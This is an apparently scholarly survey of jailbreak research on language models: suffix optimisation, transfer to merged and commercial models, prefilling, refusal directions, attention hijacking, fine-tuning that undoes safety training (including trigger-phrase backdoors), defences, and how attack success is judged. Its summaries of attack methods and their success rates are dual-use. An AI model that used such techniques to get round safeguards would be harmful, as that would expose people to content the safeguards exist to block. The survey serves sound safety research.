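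These results show that preference optimisation doesn't make a model robust to every attack. Llama 2 13B, on which GCG had gained an average of 4 points, complied with all 50 requests. Computing power doesn't seem to account for the difference. Meade and colleagues' searches ran for about 1,730 steps on average, or nearly 900,000 evaluations per request if all 25 requests were in use throughout. Random search was limited to 10,000 iterations and ten restarts, or 100,000 evaluations, and usually needed only one run.

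However, Meade and colleagues looked for one suffix that would work on 25 requests, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues found a new suffix for each request and kept only the template fixed. So a universal suffix for Llama 2 13B could still be hard to find. Like PRS, Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack mixes coherent and incoherent text. The template achieved nothing by itself on Llama 2, but it still helped the suffix.

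The results also don't show that supervised fine-tuning is just as good. Andriushchenko and colleagues also reached 100% on Vicuna-13B, and when an attack always succeeds, the success rate can't show which model was harder to break. The effort required is a better measure, and it varied greatly among models that had all gone through preference optimisation. A fixed template was enough for GPT-3.5, while Llama 2 required a search with a carefully chosen starting point. Whether a model had RLHF is therefore a fairly poor guide to how hard it is to jailbreak.

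A model's resistance can depend heavily on the form of the attack. Against R2D2, which was trained specifically to withstand GCG, the template with random search and self-transfer succeeded only 12% of the time. A different prompt, which gave the model an example of a harmful answer to imitate, succeeded 90% of the time without any suffix, and adding random search raised this to 100%.

Claude's interface didn't reveal probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues tried prompts with suffixes optimised on GPT-4.

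| Claude model | Success of prompts transferred from GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% |
| 2.1 | 0% |
| 3 Haiku | 98% |
| 3 Sonnet | 100% |
| 3 Opus | 0% |
| 3.5 Sonnet | 96% |

Transfer either worked almost every time or not at all, even among models from one developer. The prompts included the handwritten template, and the researchers made repeated attempts at each request, so the figures are higher than the suffix alone would have produced. Prefilling the answer, which Anthropic's interface allowed, succeeded on every Claude version, including Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus, which had resisted the transferred prompts. However, GPT-4, which judged the answers, wrongly counted about 20% of those from Claude 2.1 as successes.

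### Transfer within a family of models

Zou and colleagues' guess about Vicuna implies that suffixes should transfer best between closely related models. Open models now have many close relatives, because developers often merge several fine-tuned versions of the same model by combining their weights. If $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\theta_k$ a version fine-tuned on task $k$, a simple merged model is

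$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_k \alpha_k(\theta_k - \theta_0)$$

where the coefficients $\alpha_k$ set how much each version contributes.

In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) attack a merged model without knowing which models were merged or with what coefficients. They assume only that the attacker knows the original model. The attacker makes substitute merges and alternates between improving the suffix against the current merge and adjusting the coefficients to find the merge that best resists the suffix.

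Suppose one suffix has losses of 0.2 and 2.4 on two merged models, and another has losses of 1.5 and 1.6. The first has the lower average, but it will probably fail on the second model. Zhe and colleagues' method ranks the second suffix higher because its worst loss is lower.

The new attack was built using merges of three fine-tuned versions of a model and tested on merges of two others. Across six model families, it succeeded between 61.3% and 89.1% of the time, compared with 11.0% to 23.5% for GCG. The main comparison favours the new method, because GCG's suffixes came from the original model alone, not from substitute merges. The new method's advantage also varies by family. AutoDAN (Liu), which uses a similar kind of search, reached 77.2% on the DeepSeek family but only 3.2% on Llama 2 13B, where the new method reached 61.3%.

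A perplexity filter did not change these success rates, so the suffixes were presumably much more fluent than GCG's. These suffixes transferred far less well to families built on a different original model. Zhe and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness comes from pretraining. But their original models were chat versions, such as Llama 2 7B Chat, which already had safety training. Each family therefore shared both pretraining and safety training, and the weakness could come from either.

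Commercial models are less closely related to anything an attacker can download. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gibberish attacks still work, but they transfer less well from open models as companies' training methods have diverged. Attackers now do better by searching for attacks directly on the target model through its ordinary interface. The most effective combination uses social engineering to bring the model close to complying and optimisation to make the attack reliable. Andriushchenko and colleagues did something similar with a template and a suffix.

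### Differences between developers and training objectives

Recent commercial models also differ greatly in how well they resist the same attacks. The nonprofit FAR.AI tested 1,500 combinations of published jailbreak techniques on each of four models. It counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as cybersecurity. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok, while more than $14,200 of searching found none on the Claude and GPT models.

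These figures measure all of a developer's safeguards together, so they don't isolate the effect of training. But they do show that comparing training methods across models from different companies can be misleading.

Results are more complicated when experiments hold the model fixed. *Objective Matters* (2026) fine-tuned the already aligned Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary tasks, using several training objectives. When the model was trained on mathematics problems, its vulnerability to a DAN prompt was similar for all objectives at first. With more data, it rose most steeply under supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and much more slowly under ORPO. This experiment measures how task training erodes existing safety, not how well each method instils it. Still, DPO and ORPO both learn from preferences, and their results differed widely, which is a reason not to treat preference optimisation as a single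 method.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared using DPO to teach safety with methods that steer a model's internal activations. With the same safety data, two handwritten jailbreaks, AIM and refusal suppression, succeeded least often against the DPO model. Both attacks are coherent, so the result doesn't show whether DPO helps against suffixes. Further fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the protection. The attacks' success rate on the DPO model rose by an average of 27 percentage points, more than for any of the steering methods, although it was still the lowest.

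## What jailbreaks change inside the model, and why fine-tuning undoes refusal

Attack success rates measure how often refusal fails, but not which part of the model's behaviour fails. With open models, researchers can compare a chat model's probabilities with those it had before safety training. They can also read the network's activations while it processes a jailbreak, and change them to see whether refusal returns. Many of their findings concern the first few words of the answer and the template tokens just before it.

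### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins, which they call shallow safety alignment. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a chat version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

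An opening like this is enough to make a model without safety training look safe. Qi and colleagues gave the same requests to the pretrained versions of both models and wrote the first words of the answer themselves. GPT-4 then judged how many answers were harmful:

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B, pretrained | Gemma 7B, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
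| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These models learned during pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training can achieve most of its effect just by making the opening words of a refusal likely.

Researchers compared a chat model's prediction for each token of harmful answers with the pretrained model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the pretrained model would.

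Suppose a pretrained model agrees to a harmful request with probability 0.5 and, having agreed, gives harmful content with probability 0.9. If safety training cuts the probability of agreeing to 0.001 but leaves the second probability unchanged, the model complies 0.09% of the time and passes any ordinary safety test. An attacker who gets the model to start by agreeing still succeeds 90% of the time.

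Qi and colleagues trace this to both stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the example answers refuse from the first word, because people don't naturally write answers that begin to help with a crime and then break off. In RLHF, once the model reliably opens with a refusal, harmful continuations hardly ever appear among the answers it generates, so training can't penalise them. This limits the advantage preference optimisation should have over supervised fine-tuning from being able to penalise harmful answers directly.

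### Getting past the opening

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer, so the model can't begin with a refusal. Anyone who runs an open model can do this. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer to Llama 2 7B Chat, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens the rate was 57.0%, so the first five accounted for most of the effect. Even with 40 tokens, the model didn't produce harmful content in 43% of cases, which suggests that its safety training has some influence beyond the opening.

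Prefix injection and GCG achieve the same effect indirectly, by getting the model to write an agreeable opening itself. An attacker can also sample many answers with unusual settings until one does not start with a refusal, which worked on 54.9% of the requests.

Shallow alignment explains persuasion and role-play attacks less well. Attacks such as PAIR don't target particular opening words in the response, and a model may comply with a well-disguised request because the request as a whole resembles ones it should answer.

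### Training a model to recover

If safety training stops too early in the answer, developers can extend it. Qi and colleagues made 256 "safety recovery examples", each consisting of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They trained the model to switch to the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, with the loss

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

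Half of the time $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They also included harmless instructions paired with the original model's answers, to keep the model from becoming less helpful. Meta's training pipeline isn't public, so they applied this training to the finished Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
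| Prefilling with 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling with 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the same set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, on the same set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

On a standard test of helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The prefilling result is impressive but not very surprising, since the training included almost exactly this situation. GCG is a harder test, and it still succeeded nearly one time in five. Either its suffixes do more than induce the opening of a response, or the extra training carries over only partly to prompts that contain gibberish.

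Standard DPO tends to be shallow, but a later preference optimisation method, in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), reaches deeper into the answer. Across three models, its average suppression of the tokens between the 20th and 100th in unsafe answers was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. Models trained with it also resisted prefilling better.

Even when a model's refusal is shallow and it would ordinarily keep writing a harmful answer, its internal state can still contain information that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, and read the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart at these tokens as the answer went on. The last token of the answer itself gave a much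 weaker signal.

### The refusal direction

At each layer, the network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across that list. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Arditi and colleagues established in 2024 that refusal depends on a single direction. The finding covered 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

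The calculation is simple. Researchers run a set of harmful prompts $H$ and a set of harmless prompts $B$ through the model and record the activation $a(x)$ at one layer and one token, usually among the template tokens before the answer. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} a(x)$$

To remove the direction from an activation $a$, they scale $r$ to length 1, call the result $\hat r$, and subtract the part of $a$ that lies along it:

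$$a' = a - (\hat r \cdot a)\,\hat r$$

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the harmful prompts average (4, 5) and the harmless ones (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4), and $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (4, 3) has a component of 4.8 along $\hat r$. Removing it leaves (1.12, −0.84), which has no component along $\hat r$.

Removing the direction throughout the network makes the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Both interventions require white-box access but no jailbreak prompt or retraining.

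Any change to a model's activations might affect how often it refuses, so experiments on the refusal direction need a comparison with random directions. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) makes this comparison in eight models. Inserting certain text at the end of a prompt had made the models refuse more often, and subtracting the refusal direction removed 41% to 92% of that increase. With unaltered prompts, adding the direction raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points, and adding half as much always had a smaller effect. Random directions of the same size changed the rate by at most 2 points.

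The averaged direction contains something besides refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that removing this direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, from 61.1 to 52.8. They used gradient descent to find another direction that controls refusal but leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged. Removing that direction lowered the score only to 56.7.

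### More than one direction

Using the same method, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions in which all the weights are zero or more. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the basic directions, then $0.3b_1 + 0.7b_2$ also controls refusal.

They also looked for refusal directions that don't depend on one another, and found several. They required each direction to stay unaffected when the others were removed. Two directions at right angles can still fail this test, because later layers combine them, and removing one can change how strongly the other appears in those layers.

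In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 refusal directions from separate groups of prompts. The groups covered different reasons for refusing, including harmful requests, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. On Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

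Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, though. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and which direction was added mainly affected how they refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for clarification. Removing directions had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the groups unrelated to safety.

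*Minionese* reports a distinction between harmfulness and refusal that may matter more for jailbreaks than the number of directions. Experiments in 2025 identified one direction for harmfulness, at the end of the user's instruction, and another for refusal, at the template tokens that follow. Changing each direction had a separable effect, and some jailbreaks suppressed refusal even though the model still represented the request as harmful.

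### Suffixes that take over the template tokens

Attention is the only part of the network that carries information from one token to another. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used this fact to trace how a GCG suffix takes effect. They produced 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimised on a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

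They then took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the template tokens just before the answer, which made nearly every attack fail. Blocking the flow from the suffix to the opening words of the answer stopped only a few.

A suffix does more than get the model to begin with "Sure". When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied that opening themselves, blocking the same route still stopped more than 60% of successful attacks for most suffixes. This may be why recovery training worked less well against GCG than against prefilling.

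They also tested the reverse on 300 pairs of prompts. Each pair contained a failed attack and a successful one that made the same request. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack to the failed one, which then worked in most cases even though its wording hadn't changed.

To measure how far a suffix controls these tokens, they used a dominance score. Let $y$ be the total attention output at the last template token, and $y_T$ the part of it that comes from a group of tokens $T$. The score is

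$$D_T = \frac{y_T \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

and the scores of all the groups add up to 1. Suppose the total is (10, 0), and the suffix contributes (9, 2), the request (0.5, −1) and the rest of the prompt (0.5, −1). The suffix then has a score of 0.9, and the other two have 0.05 each. Ben-Tov and colleagues call such dominance hijacking. In successful GCG attacks, the suffix dominated the later layers and the request's contribution almost disappeared.

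This offers a fairly direct explanation of how a suffix suppresses the refusal direction. Researchers find that direction by comparing the activations that harmful and harmless requests produce at the template tokens. If little information from the request reaches those tokens, their activations should contain less of whatever distinguishes a harmful request. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the suffix contributes, not which directions it strengthens, so this reduction is still an inference.

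Suffixes that hijack more strongly also tend to be more universal. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between hijacking strength at the model's 20th layer and the share of requests broken was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The relationship held even when hijacking was measured only on prompts that the model had refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful jailbreaks. The correlation leaves much of the variation between suffixes unexplained, but the most universal ones all had exceptionally high hijacking strength.

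Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this more directly by rewarding suffixes for hijacking during the search. The average suffix found using a single request then worked on 20.9% of requests to Gemma 2 2B, up from 11.2%, and on 9.5% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, up from 2.1%. On Qwen2.5 1.5B the gain was small, from 35.1% to 38.6%.

Their mitigation weakens the route without having to locate the start of a suffix. For every prompt, it finds the 1% of connections from the user's text to the template tokens that have the highest attention scores, and reduces their contribution to a tenth of its original value. They chose GCG prompts that succeeded about 60% of the time on each undefended model.

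| Model | GCG success after mitigation | Change in score on MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.3% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 16.3% | −0.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | −0.6 points |

The suffixes in this test came from searches on undefended models. An attacker who knew about the mitigation might find suffixes that spread their influence over more connections, so these figures are weak evidence about adaptive attacks.

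### Ordinary features inside unreadable suffixes

Hijacking describes how strongly a suffix affects the model, but not what the suffix conveys. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) suspected that some suffixes encode features of ordinary text, such as a style of answer. They had a model rewrite the answers to 1,000 harmless prompts in a point-by-point style. Then, without using any harmful requests, they searched for one suffix that would make a chat model answer in this style. They did the same with answers written as poems.

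| Style | Llama 2 7B: harmless answers in the style | Llama 2 7B: success on harmful requests | Mistral 7B: harmless answers in the style | Mistral 7B: success on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point by point | 87.0% | 67.8% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| Poem | 88.4% | 0% | 77.0% | 66.8% |

Both suffixes imposed their style on Llama 2, but only the point-by-point one broke its refusals, so imposing a style is not enough by itself to jailbreak the model. Shallow alignment may explain the difference, because an answer in points tends to open with "1." instead of a refusal's "I cannot", while a poem can open with almost anything. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

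They also did the reverse, optimising suffixes on harmful requests and then adding them to harmless ones. One suffix that jailbroke Llama 2 on 77.8% of harmful requests also made it answer 78.6% of harmless prompts in bullet points. Two others made the model repeat itself or write its answer like a program in BASIC, an old programming language. Those two were arbitrary vectors that match no actual tokens, so a user couldn't type them. Not every suffix had a recognisable effect, and Zhao and colleagues picked their examples by inspection, so it is unclear how common such features are. Wang and Qi's suffix with typesetting code, which made Llama 2 write its answers as theorems, seems to be another example.

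A separate measurement is consistent with the hijacking results. Zhao and colleagues compared Llama 2's final internal state for a request with a suffix to its states for the request alone and the suffix alone. When the suffix was a row of exclamation marks, the combined state had a correlation of 0.99 with the request's state and 0.01 with the suffix's. With a GCG suffix, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.73. A working suffix that reads as gibberish can therefore still push the model toward an ordinary kind of answer.

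### Readable and unreadable jailbreaks compared

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text on 30 harmful requests to Gemma 2 2B. One kind was a handwritten jailbreak like those Wei and colleagues tested, which tells the model to begin by agreeing and then cooperate. The other four were harmless: random text, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and demands for a friendly greeting.

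The handwritten jailbreaks also hijacked the template tokens strongly, but the GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much to those tokens as any other kind of text. When the GCG search started from a handwritten jailbreak, it began with stronger hijacking and usually found more universal suffixes. On this model, the coherent and incoherent attacks appear to use the same mechanism to different degrees.

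Other research supports the idea that different jailbreaks produce a similar change inside the model. According to Ben-Tov and colleagues, two 2024 studies, one by Ball and colleagues and one by Arditi and colleagues, found that jailbreaks move the model's state just before the answer away from directions associated with harmfulness. This seems to conflict slightly with the finding in *Minionese* that a model may still represent a request as harmful during a jailbreak. Both findings can hold if the representation of harmfulness remains at the user's tokens and the jailbreak keeps it from reaching the template tokens.

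But different prompts can have the same effect through different mechanisms. A GCG suffix leaves the harmful request in place and outweighs its influence on the model. PAIR or a persuasion attack rewrites the request, so there may be no separate instruction to outweigh. Ben-Tov and colleagues included no stories, characters or persuasive arguments, and they did most of their analysis on a model with only two billion parameters. The evidence for a common mechanism is reasonable for short commands placed after a request, but limited for other coherent jailbreaks.

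### Removing refusal by fine-tuning

An attacker who can fine-tune a model doesn't need a jailbreak prompt. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and others showed that a few harmful examples are enough to undo safety training, and Zhan and colleagues removed RLHF protections from GPT-4 by fine-tuning it. Qi and colleagues repeated one of these attacks in 2024, using 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of harmful answers from Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

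Shallow alignment helps explain the speed. If the aligned model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001 and each later token 0.6, the fine-tuning loss is 6.9 on the first token and only 0.5 on each of the others, so the first token affects the update most. In the experiment, the early tokens had by far the largest gradients, and the model's predictions changed most at those positions. Fine-tuning only had to reverse what safety training had changed, because the model already knew how to write a harmful answer.

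Qi and colleagues tested this explanation by protecting the first five tokens. Their loss multiplies the usual gradient for the token at position $t$ by a weight

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

which starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model. A larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. If fine-tuning has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1, the weight is about 0.02 at $\beta_t = 2$, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, and about 0.89 at $\beta_t = 0.1$, the setting for later ones. These are the shares of harmful answers from Llama 2 7B Chat:

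| Fine-tuning data | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | With the first tokens protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples of an absolutely obedient assistant | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase, tested with the phrase | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Summaries of conversations | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
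| School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The last three datasets are harmless, yet two of them weakened refusal considerably. The damage depends on the model. The chat version of Gemma 7B gave harmful answers less than 3% of the time after fine-tuning on the same datasets. The trigger attack is especially hard for a provider to detect by testing the fine-tuned model, because Llama 2 gave harmful answers only 7.6% of the time without the trigger phrase.

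Protecting the first tokens barely affected performance on two of the harmless tasks but lowered accuracy in mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%. A company can require this protection when customers fine-tune through its service, but not when people fine-tune downloaded weights. Recovery training changes the model itself, but the resulting model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

Zhao and colleagues showed that harmless data can do as much damage as harmful data if it has a strong enough style. They used GPT-4 to filter out anything harmful, then fine-tuned several models on 1,000 examples at a time. Before fine-tuning, none of the models complied with any of the harmful test requests.

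| Harmless fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 20.2% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Poems | 14.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| Point-by-point answers | 80.4% | 75.2% | 72.7% |
| Answers in the style of BASIC programs | 52.3% | 91.9% | 99.2% |

The BASIC style came from a suffix that Zhao and colleagues had found using harmful examples, so it wasn't an arbitrary choice. The point-by-point style was arbitrary, and many legitimate customers would want their model to answer that way. A provider that screens training data only for harmful content would have approved both datasets. OpenAI released these versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in 2024, and newer models may behave differently. But the general problem remains. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), harmless fine-tuning also weakened safety that a model had learned through DPO.

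### Behaviour that training leaves possible

Fine-tuning can restore harmful answers within a few updates because the aligned model could still produce them. Wolf and colleagues proved that an attacker who can change only the prompt can also bring out any behavior that training leaves possible, if the prompt is long enough. Their mixture model shows how long it has to be.

If the ill-behaved part starts with weight $\alpha$, and each sentence is $c$ times as likely under it as under the well-behaved part, then raising its weight to at least one half takes

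$$n \ge \frac{\log\big((1-\alpha)/\alpha\big)}{\log c}$$

sentences. In the first section's example, with $\alpha = 0.001$ and $c = 3$, that meant seven. If better training makes $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs 13. The required length grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, so making bad behaviour rarer buys surprisingly little protection as long as the assumptions hold.

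The result depends heavily on $c$. At $c = 1.05$, the attacker needs 142 sentences for the original $\alpha$. If $c$ falls to 1 after the first few sentences, making the two parts indistinguishable, even an unlimited prompt may not be enough. The theorem also assumes a context window large enough for the prompt, and it proves that a suitable prompt exists without showing how to find one. A filter outside the model could still block the prompt or the answer.

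The mixture is an idealisation. It implies that harmful words already in the conversation are evidence for the ill-behaved part, which fits how prefilling works on the ordinary Llama 2. But after Qi and colleagues trained the model on recovery examples, prefilling 40 tokens of a harmful answer led to further harmful content only 4.5% of the time. Training can therefore change how strongly a model responds to such evidence, as well as how likely it is to misbehave at the start. The theorem rules out safety for models that keep behaving like the mixture, but how closely a real model must match the mixture for the theorem to apply is an open question.

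## How attack success is measured, and how the two kinds compare

Researchers have used very different judges to decide whether an attack has worked, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues show in *JailMeter* (2026). The original evaluation of GCG used the simplest kind, which looks for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every answer without one as a success.

This rule can be wrong in both directions. Suppose someone asks how to fold a paper crane. The reply "Paper cranes are a lovely tradition, and many people enjoy making them" counts as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it explains nothing. A reply that begins "I'm sorry your last one tore. Start with a square sheet" and goes on to give full instructions counts as a refusal because it contains "I'm sorry".

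### What the 2024 benchmarks standardised

Later judges are mostly language models that read the original request and the answer and return a verdict. Three benchmarks from 2024 were meant to make these verdicts comparable, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how they differ. HarmBench is a common framework for comparing automated attacks and models' refusals, with classifiers trained to decide whether each attack worked. JailbreakBench fixes the requests, the attacker's assumed access and the evaluation settings, and requires researchers to publish their attack prompts. A language model labels each answer safe or unsafe.

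StrongREJECT grades the quality of the answer. Its judge checks whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the answer is. Souly and colleagues, who introduced it, argue that a yes-or-no verdict can overstate an attack's success, because a model may avoid refusing and still give little useful information. If someone asks for forbidden recipe X and the model says to gather the ingredients and combine them carefully, a lenient judge may accept the answer, but it should get a low score for specificity.

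### How far judges disagree

Huang and colleagues compared eight published judging methods on answers that are hard to classify. They combined 60 harmful questions with 11 attacks, sent the resulting 660 prompts to GPT-4o mini and discarded answers containing refusal phrases. People then labelled 330 of the remaining answers, counting an answer as a jailbreak only if it showed a correct understanding of the request and answered it completely. They labelled 73 as jailbreaks, whereas all 330 would count under a rule that checks only for refusal phrases.

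The table shows some of the methods, with success rates calculated from the error rates that Huang and colleagues report.

| Judge | Resulting success rate | Share of real jailbreaks accepted | Share of accepted answers that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| JailbreakRadar's prompt | 92% | 99% | 24% |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 35% | 85% | 53% |
| HarmBench's prompt for a general model | 34% | 81% | 53% |
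| Human labels | 22% | – | – |
| JailMeter | 22% | 95% | 93% |
| StrongREJECT | 8% | 26% | 69% |
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 0% | 0% | – |

The reported success rate on the same answers could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the evaluation method. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect much of this difference between methods. The method with Llama Guard was right on 78% of the answers because it classified every answer as a failed attack, and 78% were.

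Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. Llama Guard checks for violations of a safety policy, while Huang and colleagues require a complete answer, so a response that gives half of a dangerous procedure could reasonably count as a failure for them and a violation for a policy judge. Their own definition at least seems clear enough to apply consistently. Three people independently labelled 100 of the answers, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86. This statistic corrects the observed agreement $P_o$ for the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance:

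$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

For example, agreement of 0.95 where chance alone would produce 0.65 gives a kappa of about 0.86.

JailMeter, Huang and colleagues' method, removes irrelevant text from an answer before judging it. One model call splits the answer into small units of meaning, and another selects those that are relevant to the original question. Two more calls score the selection for relevance and conciseness, and JailMeter revises the selection until the combined score stops improving. A final call compares the selected text with the question. Without the selection steps, accuracy falls from 97.3% to 87.9%. The full method needs about ten model calls per answer, so Huang and colleagues also trained a small model to do the same job in one call, with 95.2% accuracy.

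A more capable model can be a worse judge. JailMeter's accuracy fell to 91.2% when GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5.1 made no correct acceptances when given StrongREJECT's instructions. Huang and colleagues suggest that a stronger model applies strict or lenient instructions more rigidly.

A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the kind of answers in the test. Xu and colleagues compared judges on 300 JailbreakBench examples labeled by three experts. Llama Guard's estimate of the success rate was off by only 8.3 percentage points, and a judge made of several cooperating models was off by 0.3. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this measure, so a judge can estimate the rate accurately and still misjudge individual answers. Llama Guard probably looks worse in Huang and colleagues' test partly because they had removed the obvious refusals.

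JailMeter handles only text, and an attacker could try to mislead the models it relies on. Its test set contains role-play, code, multi-turn and other attacks, but no GCG suffixes, so its accuracy on answers produced by GCG attacks is unknown.

### Jailbreaks that make answers worse

An attack can also make a model's answers less accurate. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), by Nikolić and colleagues, measures this by training models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics and biology, where answers are easy to check. If the original model gets 80% of the questions right and the jailbroken one gets 60%, the attack has reduced accuracy by a quarter. Huang and colleagues object that such questions may not represent real harmful requests, which often have no single correct answer.

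When Huang and colleagues used their small judge to retest the 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models, some attacks did much worse than their original papers had reported. These attacks typically reword the request, split it up or optimise it repeatedly, and the result can drift away from what the attacker wanted. The model then willingly answers a different question. Smaller models sometimes had lower success rates than larger ones because they couldn't follow the attack's instructions.

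Drift from the original request is mainly a risk for attacks that rewrite it, which are usually coherent. GCG leaves the request unchanged, although its suffix can still distract the model from it. Huang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Maple and colleagues did not measure capability loss separately for readable attacks and gibberish suffixes, so their results don't show whether coherent attacks reduce capability more overall. The form of the task may matter more than readability, since decoding a cipher while answering takes more work than reading a short story or a short suffix.

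### Attempts, sampling settings and requests

Suppose an attack succeeds on 5% of independent attempts at every request. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

A paper that allows ten attempts per request would therefore report 40% where a paper that allows one reports 5% for the same attack. As with Best-of-N, the rise is smaller if requests differ in difficulty. For example, an attack that always works on one request in twenty and never on the others stays at 5% however often the attacker tries.

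Sampling settings also change the result. The most common is temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours the most probable tokens. For a choice between two tokens, a temperature $T$ changes the odds as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{original odds})^{1/T}$$

If a model would start its answer with "Sure" 40% of the time and "Sorry" otherwise at a temperature of 1, it would start with "Sure" only 1.7% of the time at 0.1, the temperature Xu and colleagues used. A 60% chance of "Sure" would rise to 98.3%. A low temperature therefore turns many uncertain cases into near-certain successes or failures, and makes resending a failed prompt less useful.

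A query budget has a similar effect to a limit on attempts. Hughes and colleagues' Best-of-N attack reached 89% on GPT-4o with up to 10,000 attempts per request, but it averaged only 18% across ten models in Xu and colleagues' tests. The two studies tested different models and evidently used different budgets. In the second, Best-of-N used about 29,000 tokens per request on Llama 3 8B, where it mostly failed, and 10,000 failed attempts would have used far more tokens.

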